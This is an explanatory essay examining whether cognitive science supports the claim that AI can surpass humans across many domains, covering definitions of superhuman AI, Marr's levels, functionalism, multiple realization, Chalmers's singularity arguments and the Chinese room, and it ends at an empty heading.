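# Does cognitive science show that AI can exceed humans across many domains? The argument and the strongest objections

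## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Many arguments about its future assume that machines can outperform people across most kinds of thinking, and writers who assume this often add that it follows from what cognitive science has found about the mind and brain. The argument has four premises: that a physical mechanism produces human thinking, that what this mechanism achieves does not depend on living tissue, that people can build something that achieves it too, and that human performance is not the upper limit. The argument's strength depends a good deal on its wording, because "superhuman", "possible" and "follows from" each have more than one common meaning.

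Cognitive science is the joint study of mind and intelligence by several disciplines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996, revised 2023) lists six: psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. Psychologists run experiments on people, often undergraduates. Linguists look for the principles that make "She hit the ball" grammatical in English and "She the hit ball" ungrammatical. Neuroscientists record from neurons, scan brains and study patients with brain damage, while anthropologists live among the people whose thinking they want to understand. AI researchers build computer models, and philosophers examine what words like "representation" mean. The field took shape in the mid-1950s, around when the psychologist George Miller compiled evidence that short-term memory holds only about seven items. If anything unites the field, it is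 the hypothesis that thinking is best understood as computational procedures working on mental representations, which are structures in the mind that stand for things.

Because AI is on that list, the phrase "cognitive science shows" is ambiguous. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, who gave the field two goals: getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and using computers to simulate people to find out how people work. A program can achieve the first goal without teaching psychologists anything. So when someone cites cognitive science to support a claim about machines, it is worth checking whether the evidence comes from the study of minds or only from the performance of other machines.

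### Superhuman performance

Superhuman AI means AI that gets better results than the best people across many domains. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it was superhuman in only one domain.

A widely used scheme separates the two parts of this definition. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and on generality (how many tasks it does that well). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the thresholds for performance: the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and better than every human for "Superhuman". According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh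 and Gabriel also object that the scheme allows only "narrow" and "general" systems, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. The objection seems fair, because "many domains" is also a matter of degree and there is no agreed number of domains that counts as "many".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition more exact than that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Superhuman AI falls between the two, since it has to beat the best individuals but not whole research fields. Other definitions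 use quite different tests. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a proposal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that one system should succeed at three or more of five set tasks. One of these is a version of the challenge to make a cup of coffee, which partly tests physical skill. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for generality. A claim that AGI is near or already here therefore means little without a definition.

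It is hard to measure AI systems against "the best people". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. As Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, a system could reach the 99th percentile of that sample on all ten faculties and still fall short of the best people alive, because no practical sample captures the full human range.

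Burnell and colleagues also state that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does it. This leaves three other questions open. The first is whether the system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. The second is whether it understands, in the sense of grasping what its words and symbols are about. People have long disputed whether such understanding is anything more than performing well. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, hold that chatbots mostly equal people in linguistic competence, but that the extent of their understanding remains unclear and they apparently lack awareness. The third question is whether the system is human-like, meaning that it gets its results by the steps a person would take and makes the mistakes a person would make.

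Exceeding humans at a task is different from having experience or working the way humans do. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long multiplication, yet hardly anyone credits it with experience or a human way of working. A psychologist may also build a program that forgets a word list at the same rate as students, which makes it human-like by design but not better than humans at anything. A system without experience can still really perform a task. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example of a computer that composes in the style of Bach. The computer really does write music, whatever the quality of that music.

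### "Possible" and "follows from"

Some things are logically impossible. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936, and better engineering cannot change it. Other things are logically possible but break the laws of physics, such as sending a signal faster than light. And some things that logic allows are out of reach in practice because they would take more time, data, energy or knowledge than people could ever have.

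The standard example of the practical barrier is perfect chess. In 1950 Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out what it would take to calculate every line of play to the end. As Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, sets out the sum, a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move. Hsu reckons that modern hardware is perhaps a hundred million times faster, which makes no real difference. (The line between physics and practice blurs here: the complete tree of games would not fit in the universe, though a cleverer method, if there is one, might not need the complete tree.)

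Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but needs resources that grow out of reach as the problem gets larger. It matters which problem they mean, because perfect chess may be beyond any machine, yet chess programs beat every human player. These programs use heuristics, which Rapaport defines as algorithms for a different but related problem whose solution is good enough for the original one.

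Something is possible in principle if logic and physics allow it, and possible in practice if it also meets every other constraint. Van Rooij and colleagues accuse present-day AI researchers of treating the first as if it were the second. They repeat the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, but they deny that anyone can feasibly build a machine with human-level thinking by training it on human behaviour. These two claims are consistent, whether or not the second is true.

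"Follows from" has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, a conclusion follows when it cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, it follows from the rules of chess and a little mathematics that there is a best way to play, even if nobody has seen it played. In the looser sense, a conclusion follows when the evidence makes it likely but not certain, as when we conclude that a program that has won its last thousand games will probably win the next one.

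Rapaport claims that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI won't match human thinking, which is weaker than a proof that it will. A failed search for an obstacle is some evidence that there isn't one, and better evidence if able people did the searching, but it is not proof. Superhuman AI could also be possible, and people could have good reason to think so, without that reason coming from cognitive science, just as aeroplanes fly faster than falcons although no ornithologist established that they do.

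### One sum at three levels

One person adds 37 and 25 with pencil and paper, another uses an abacus, and a phone's chip does it electrically. All three get 62. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening of a book on vision, Marr (1982) offered a way to decide whether they are doing the same thing. He argued that nobody fully understands a device that processes information until they can describe it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries the procedure out.

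The level of the problem concerns what a device computes and why. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that buying an item and returning it comes to zero. Together these conditions specify addition, whether it is done with a pencil, beads or a chip.

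The procedure consists of a way of representing the numbers and a series of steps for working on them. The person with the pencil writes Arabic numerals, adds 7 and 5, puts down 2 and carries 1. The abacus user does much the same with beads, clearing one rod and pushing up a bead on the next. The chip typically works in binary, where 37 is 100101 and 25 is 11001. The notation affects which tasks are easy. A power of ten is easy to spot in Arabic numerals and a power of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The hardware is the level below the procedure, and in these cases it is neurons and graphite, fingers and beads, or transistors.

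The answer depends on the level. The person and the abacus solve the same problem with roughly the same procedure. The chip solves that problem too, but has little else in common with them. Systems that give the same answers may work differently, and a difference in material doesn't show that one system can't do the other's sums.

Marr and Tomaso Poggio studied how the brain recovers depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. They published one algorithm for the task in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on what people see persuaded them that the brain uses something like the later algorithm, not the earlier one. Their account of the problem stayed the same. This method is useful for finding out whether a machine thinks as people do, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, so errors often reveal more about the procedure than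 successes do.

The levels are still related. Marr called them loosely coupled and noted that hardware suits some procedures better than others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer had about as many wires as switching elements, which favours doing things one after another. According to the entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers go further. They treat the levels as different simplifications of a single mechanism and distrust any explanation that stays on one of them. A claim about one level sometimes carries over to another, but not always.

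### Computation, function and material

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation, or can be understood as one. These are different claims. An astronomer's computer can calculate a planet's path, though the planet itself does no calculation. Rapaport draws the same distinction for the mind. Human cognition might be *computable*, meaning that some program could do what it does, even if brains do not *compute* it. People who argue about whether the brain is a computer are often arguing about whether it computes cognition, but the prospects of AI depend mainly on whether cognition is computable.

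Functionalism defines each kind of mental state by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states, not by what it is made of. Similarly, the carried 1 in the shopkeeper's sum may be a pencil mark, a bead or a voltage, and it counts as a carried 1 because of its effect on the next column. Functionalism does not require minds to be anything more than brains. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains that some philosophers use it to argue that they are nothing more, because whatever plays the role of pain in a person will almost certainly turn out to be a state of the brain.

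Philosophers use the term "multiple realization" when the same state occurs in physically different systems. Addition is a simple example. For minds, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Hilary Putnam made the idea prominent in 1967 by arguing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, though they are unlikely to share one kind of brain state. How many such cases hold up under close inspection is disputed.

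Substrate independence is the stronger claim that a capacity does not depend on the material that carries it out. Realizing a capacity in two or three materials does not establish this, because those materials may share a physical property that others lack. The claim also depends on how one describes the capacity. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays an unbeatable game of noughts and crosses. Wood is adequate if the capacity is never losing, but not if it also includes answering within a microsecond. Genewein and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the ability of an AI program to move from one computer to another. Ordinary software clearly has this ability, but that leaves open whether anything brains do could move to a computer.

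A cognitive architecture is the fixed set of components, such as memory, learning and control, that a mind or program uses for every task. A shopkeeper learns that 7 and 5 make 12, but the memory that stores this fact and the process that retrieves it are part of the architecture. Researchers write such architectures as working programs. ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, specifies memory structures, mental operations and limits on processing, and researchers compare it with both the goals people pursue and activity in the brain. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith described in 2013, uses simulated neurons that fire in all-or-nothing pulses to perform a range of cognitive tasks. Engineers also use "architecture" to mean the arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections, which by itself is not a theory of how anyone thinks.

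## The argument from human minds to machines that surpass them

Writers who rely on this argument seldom set it out in full. Numbered for reference, its four premises are:

1. A physical mechanism produces human thinking.
2. What this mechanism achieves does not depend on living tissue.
3. People can build something that achieves it too.
4. Human performance is not the upper limit.

The conclusion is that people can build superhuman AI.

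Strictly speaking, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that people can build a machine as capable as a person, and that far more capable machines are physically possible, but that no method available to people could produce them. Then all four premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the argument to be valid, premise 4 has to mean that human performance is not the upper limit *of what people can build*, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

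The premises also draw on different sciences. Premise 1 rests on physics and biology, with support from neuroscience research on what people lose when part of the brain is damaged. Cognitive science contributes most to premise 2, through its computer models of thinking and its cases of multiple realization. Premise 3 is a claim about engineering, although biology supplies a working example of what engineers would need to build. Premise 4 draws on physics and the theory of computation for where the outer limits lie, on biology for whether evolution is likely to have reached them, and on psychology for how narrow some human limits are, such as the limit on short-term memory.

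### Turing and Good

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gave early arguments for premises 2 and 3. Turing argued that electricity can't be what matters, although some of his readers thought it significant that computers and nervous systems both run on it. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century, was to run on wheels and cards, and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He also relied on the mathematical result that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states.

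Turing accepted that the brain is not a machine of that kind, because it changes continuously. He replied that the imitation needn't be exact. A differential analyser, which solves equations with continuously varying quantities, might give a slightly different value for π each time. A digital computer couldn't predict the next value, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is a good reply if performance is what counts, but it assumes that the fine detail of the brain's activity matters no more to thinking than the second decimal place does in this example.

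In support of premise 3, Turing estimated that about 10⁹ binary digits of memory would be enough for a machine to pass as a person in typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. This would resemble natural selection but work faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he spent most of his paper answering objections.

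In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in David Chalmers, *The Singularity*, 2010). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This reasoning is about what might happen once a machine surpasses people, so it adds no support to the four premises.

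### Copying a brain

Chalmers tried to supply the missing support. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which is close to superhuman AI except that it puts every system on a single scale of intelligence. He argues in three stages: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to something as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The case for human-level AI begins with brain emulation:

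1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine within centuries.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

So there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using that capacity.

By "machine" Chalmers means a system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be one, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, since he counts something as an emulation only if it roughly reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour. (John Searle and Ned Block deny that such a copy would have a mind, but that is a different matter from how well it performs.)

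Step 2 is harder to establish. Chalmers argues that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. At best, this shows that emulation is possible in principle, since simulating a brain particle by particle might be as infeasible as computing the complete tree of chess games. He also argues that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. This evidence is more relevant to a claim about practice, but much less certain.

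The argument does not depend on computationalism. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued on mathematical grounds that no ordinary computer can match the human mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, and adds that an artificial system needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some unusual quantum process, as Penrose suggests, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same process. The remaining opponents hold that nonphysical processes help to drive behaviour and that nobody can reproduce them. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong version of it, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

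### From human level to beyond it

An emulated brain would be a human-level system, and making the emulation more accurate would only make it more like the person. Chalmers therefore treats the step from human-level AI to AI+ separately. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. The argument then runs:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
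2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

So if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+, again unless something prevents it.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run the emulations faster, modify them, or learn from them how thinking works.

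He expects other methods to be extendible. Programmers improve nearly every program they write, and if a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, researchers could presumably improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. This seems right for a system that learns by trial and error, but it is less obvious for one that learns only by imitating people, since perfect imitation, like perfect emulation, would stop at the human level.

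Someone could still reject step 1 by claiming that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that there is no easy path to greater intelligence, or that people can create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers finds all three claims implausible, because evolution had no particular reason to stop near a maximum. I find this argument persuasive about what is physically possible, but less so about what people can achieve.

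### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI within centuries.

So there will be human-level AI within centuries, with the same exceptions as before.

Step 2 relies on the idea that engineers can plan ahead, which evolution could not do. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

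*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. In the second, engineers would rerun evolution's search by evolving programs on fast computers.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. They add a factor of ten for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second, so simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take about 10³⁷ calculations per second. Depending on the detail of the neuron model, their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the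 time could do 10¹⁶, and they estimated that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knows whether this would cut the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so the case for a rerun is weak.

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved here is poor evidence for that. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on most such planets. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence fails to evolve have no one to observe the failure.

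How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours tails by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

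The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of what biologists find, which is a reason to distrust it here. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if we compare ourselves only with other intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for or against this view. We then need evidence unaffected by the selection effect.

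Other animals suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't extremely hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. Observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry however rarely it evolves, but this doesn't explain why octopuses are clever too. These animals are weaker evidence about the origin of neurons, which they all inherited, or about the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

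The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how many very unlikely steps led to human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. For them, every very hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is about as long, so it gives a rough idea of how many hard locks there were. Earth had perhaps a billion years of habitability left when humans appeared. In Hanson's model, if there had been seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. A handful of hard steps therefore fits the record better than hundreds, and there was probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model doesn't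 limit how hard each step was, so even a single one could have been almost impossibly unlikely.

Human-level intelligence exists, so physics allows it, however lucky our ancestors were. The selection effect weakens only the inference that people could find such a design by searching for it, and engineers have an advantage that evolution lacked because they can study a finished brain. Chalmers's later reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), relies mainly on emulation and gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

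### Speed, copies and shared memory

A machine might outperform people without thinking any better than they do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists the advantages of digital minds over brains. Their hardware could have more and faster parts, faster internal communication, more storage and greater reliability. Their software would be easier to edit and copy, and the copies could share goals and memories. Designers could also add modules for tasks that brains handle badly.

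Turing noted that the parts of a 1950 computer were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. If an emulation of a good researcher ran a thousand times faster than the original, it would do a year's work in just under nine hours. A hundred copies would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Suppose each copy spent a month of its own time, or 44 minutes by the clock, reading a different part of the scientific literature. If the copies could pool their memories, each would then know all hundred parts. One human would need more than eight years to read them all.

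These figures are generous. A computer with fast parts may still think slowly, because it may need many operations to imitate one nerve cell. Turing treated the factor of a thousand as a margin to cover such losses. Many projects also have to wait for physical processes. If a tenth of a one-year project is spent waiting for cells to grow, the project still takes more than five weeks, however fast anyone thinks. A hundred copies of one person share the same blind spots. Copying a file is easy, but there may be no good way to merge what two copies have learned separately.

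Speed also helps only with tasks that the original mind could finish given enough time. A mouse that thought a thousand times faster would not prove theorems. Chalmers therefore does not count speed alone as intelligence. The distinction matters less for superhuman AI, which is judged by results. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If it consisted of copies of those geniuses, each would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person, which is far beyond the example above. But even a thousandfold speedup would make it possible to exceed human performance without a better way of thinking. This partly makes up for the fact that emulation is not extendible.

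### The critics of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. By his count, about four wholeheartedly expected an intelligence explosion, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. Three of the critics objected to the step from brains to machines.

In *The singularity*, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012) offers what she calls "reality checks". According to the editor's summary in *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), she argued that the brain is not computational, that replacing neurons one by one makes sense in logic but not in reality, and that values, understanding and wisdom require consciousness. She also stressed that neurons are not fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include this adaptation and the chemistry behind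 it, so the extra detail makes the task bigger without changing its nature. His reply answers the objection in principle but leaves open how much bigger the task becomes, which is the central difficulty if the problem may be intractable.

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. Chalmers answered that engineers can give an AI a robot body and others to interact with, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. Heylighen does expect superhuman intelligence to emerge, but from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain". He and Chalmers therefore disagree about what sort of system could be superhuman, and whether people would remain part of it.

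The philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and argued that the brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce in the time available. Chalmers answered that a useful emulation doesn't have to be a perfect copy, because it only has to match a brain to within the ordinary background noise of its activity. Turing used the differential analyser to make the same argument. Chalmers gave a weaker answer on complexity, allowing one century to simulate cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these estimates "are not science".

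The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that we would need a complete psychology before we could design something more intelligent than ourselves. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain in detail without much theory of how it works, and that machine learning might take a route quite unlike human thought. If Chalmers is right, engineers could build superhuman AI while cognitive scientists were still far from explaining the mind. We would then learn little from the engineers' success about whether theories in cognitive science were correct.

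### Without an explosion or a date

Several of the critics objected mainly to the intelligence explosion, which the four premises do not require. Chalmers says his case for the explosion depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

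Diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion and still leave machines better than any human. If a machine equal to the best human scores 100 on some agreed scale, it might design a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with each percentage gain half the last. The scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, and level off a little above 121, so every machine after the first is better than the best human. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the point about shrinking gains against Chalmers, but allowed that machines somewhat above human level might exist.

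The conclusion also doesn't depend on a particular date. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and it did not arrive. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A missed date suggests that the forecaster misjudged how hard the problem is, not that such a machine is impossible, though a long run of missed dates would be some evidence against premise 3.

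### Which premises carry the weight

Premise 1 is the least disputed, since the main way to deny it is to say that something nonphysical helps produce behaviour. Premise 2 is highly controversial for consciousness and less so for performance. Most of the uncertainty lies in premise 3 and the stronger reading of premise 4, because both are about what people can do with limited time, data, energy and knowledge, which the existence of brains cannot settle.

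Premises 1 and 2 also matter less once engineers have results, because they only give a reason to expect success before anyone has achieved it. A machine that outperformed the best people across many domains would establish the conclusion by itself, even if its builders could not explain how it worked and even if human thinking turned out to depend on something the machine lacked.

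## Whether thinking depends on what the brain is made of

Premise 2 is that what the human mechanism achieves does not depend on living tissue. The best-known support for it is Putnam's 1967 argument from multiple realization. His opponents identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Pain, for example, might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam doubted that all creatures in pain share one such state, because nervous systems vary a great deal between species and unrelated animals often evolve the same ability by different means. He needed only one counterexample, because his opponents' theory covered every kind of mental state. They also presented it as a law of nature, so it had to hold for any creature that physics allows, including a robot with silicon parts.

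In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument from minds to whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, but coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer share no physical property that makes them all money. Fodor accepted that each payment and each thought is a physical event, but he denied that anyone could translate the laws of economics or psychology into laws of physics.

David Lewis had already replied in 1969. A lottery has only one winning number, but that means one per week, so 61 can win one week and 03 the next. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. This saves a modest version of the identity theory, but only by granting the point that matters for AI, that different physical states can do the same job.

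A more serious problem is that all of Putnam's real examples are animals with neurons, while the silicon robots were imaginary. At best, the animals show that the layout of a nervous system can vary, but they provide little evidence about whether its material can.

### How many cases are real

Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, cast doubt even on the animal examples. They count two systems as a case of multiple realization only if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways. A red corkscrew and a blue one would not qualify, since colour makes no difference to how they work. A corkscrew and a needle that forces the cork out with compressed gas probably would. Polger and Shapiro argue that human and octopus vision, a favourite example, does not meet this criterion.

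William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that such examples can mislead because people tend to describe the mental state loosely and the brain in detail (summarised in Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, 2022). A person and an octopus are both in pain if pain is described loosely, but at that level their brains are also broadly alike. A more detailed description shows differences in their brains, but also in the causes and effects of their pain. The example therefore works only if the pain and the brains are described at different levels of detail. However, Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, applies an updated version of the test proposed by Polger and Shapiro and finds that real cases are less rare than those two suggest.

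In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suspect that most philosophers still regard multiple realization as obvious because of computers. If thinking is computation, and the same program can run on many machines, it seems to follow that thinking can too. They find two gaps in this reasoning. First, people can describe a process, such as the motion of a planet, as a computation when it isn't one, and thinking may be such a process. Second, a program considered as a piece of mathematics is abstract in the way that numbers are, with no material at all, whereas a description of a brain is abstract only because someone has left details out. Leaving them out doesn't show that the brain could do without them. Polger and Shapiro conclude that nobody should take multiple realization for granted, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

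### A weaker claim about silicon

Superhuman AI requires only that some design in silicon perform as well as the human mind, not that anyone realize the human mind in silicon. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without sharing any mental states with one, and this would be true even if Polger and Shapiro were right about every disputed case.

This reply depends on Cao's distinction between an output and the process that produces it. Some philosophers argue that problem solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao objects that this argument confuses the output with the process. Her objection counts against the claim that silicon can carry out the human process, but not against the weaker claim about outputs.

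Brains prove that some physical systems can think as well as people do. If silicon could carry out the same process, it could think as well as people too. But the weaker claim allows the process to differ, so brains don't guarantee that silicon can think that well, and the evidence has to come from machines.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, as the most plausible artificial realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. Some of these networks also predict activity in human brains quite well. Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could reproduce all of its functions together. But she is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter there. Her position is therefore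 compatible with machines that exceed people at many individual tasks. Neither she nor Putnam can settle by argument whether a single system can do this across many domains.

### Searle's room and Block's nation

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook and Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions, he looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

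One reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand a word. Another reply is to put the program in a robot, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's answer that a camera only supplies more symbols to shuffle. They think consciousness depends on the physical organisation of systems with a metabolism, and leave open whether people could build such a system.

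None of this is a reason to expect worse answers from a machine. Searle stipulated that the answers in his story are good, because bad answers would only show that the program was bad. He also accepted premise 1. He held that brains are machines, and that another machine with the same causal powers could think.

In practice, the room would be extremely slow. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. At one calculation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per word. This does not affect his argument about understanding, but it would ruin the room's performance, and the more threatening objections rely on this sort of practical limit.

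The philosopher Ned Block has argued that consciousness involves more than functional relations between inputs and outputs. In 1978 he imagined the population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the job of one neuron and the network controlling an artificial body. If functional relations were enough for consciousness, as functionalists hold, the network would feel pain when someone injured the body. Block found this hard to believe. Functionalists can answer that it is just as hard to see how a mass of cells could feel pain, although we know that one does. The thought experiment assumes that the body behaves like a person's, whether or not the network feels pain.

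Block's 1981 example is more directly about intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk like a person, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but not to a claim about results. In any case, nobody could build the machine. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 40 remarks could go 10¹²⁰ ways, the same number as in Shannon's calculation for chess, so any real machine that talks well must do something cleverer than look up its replies.

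### Consciousness and living cells

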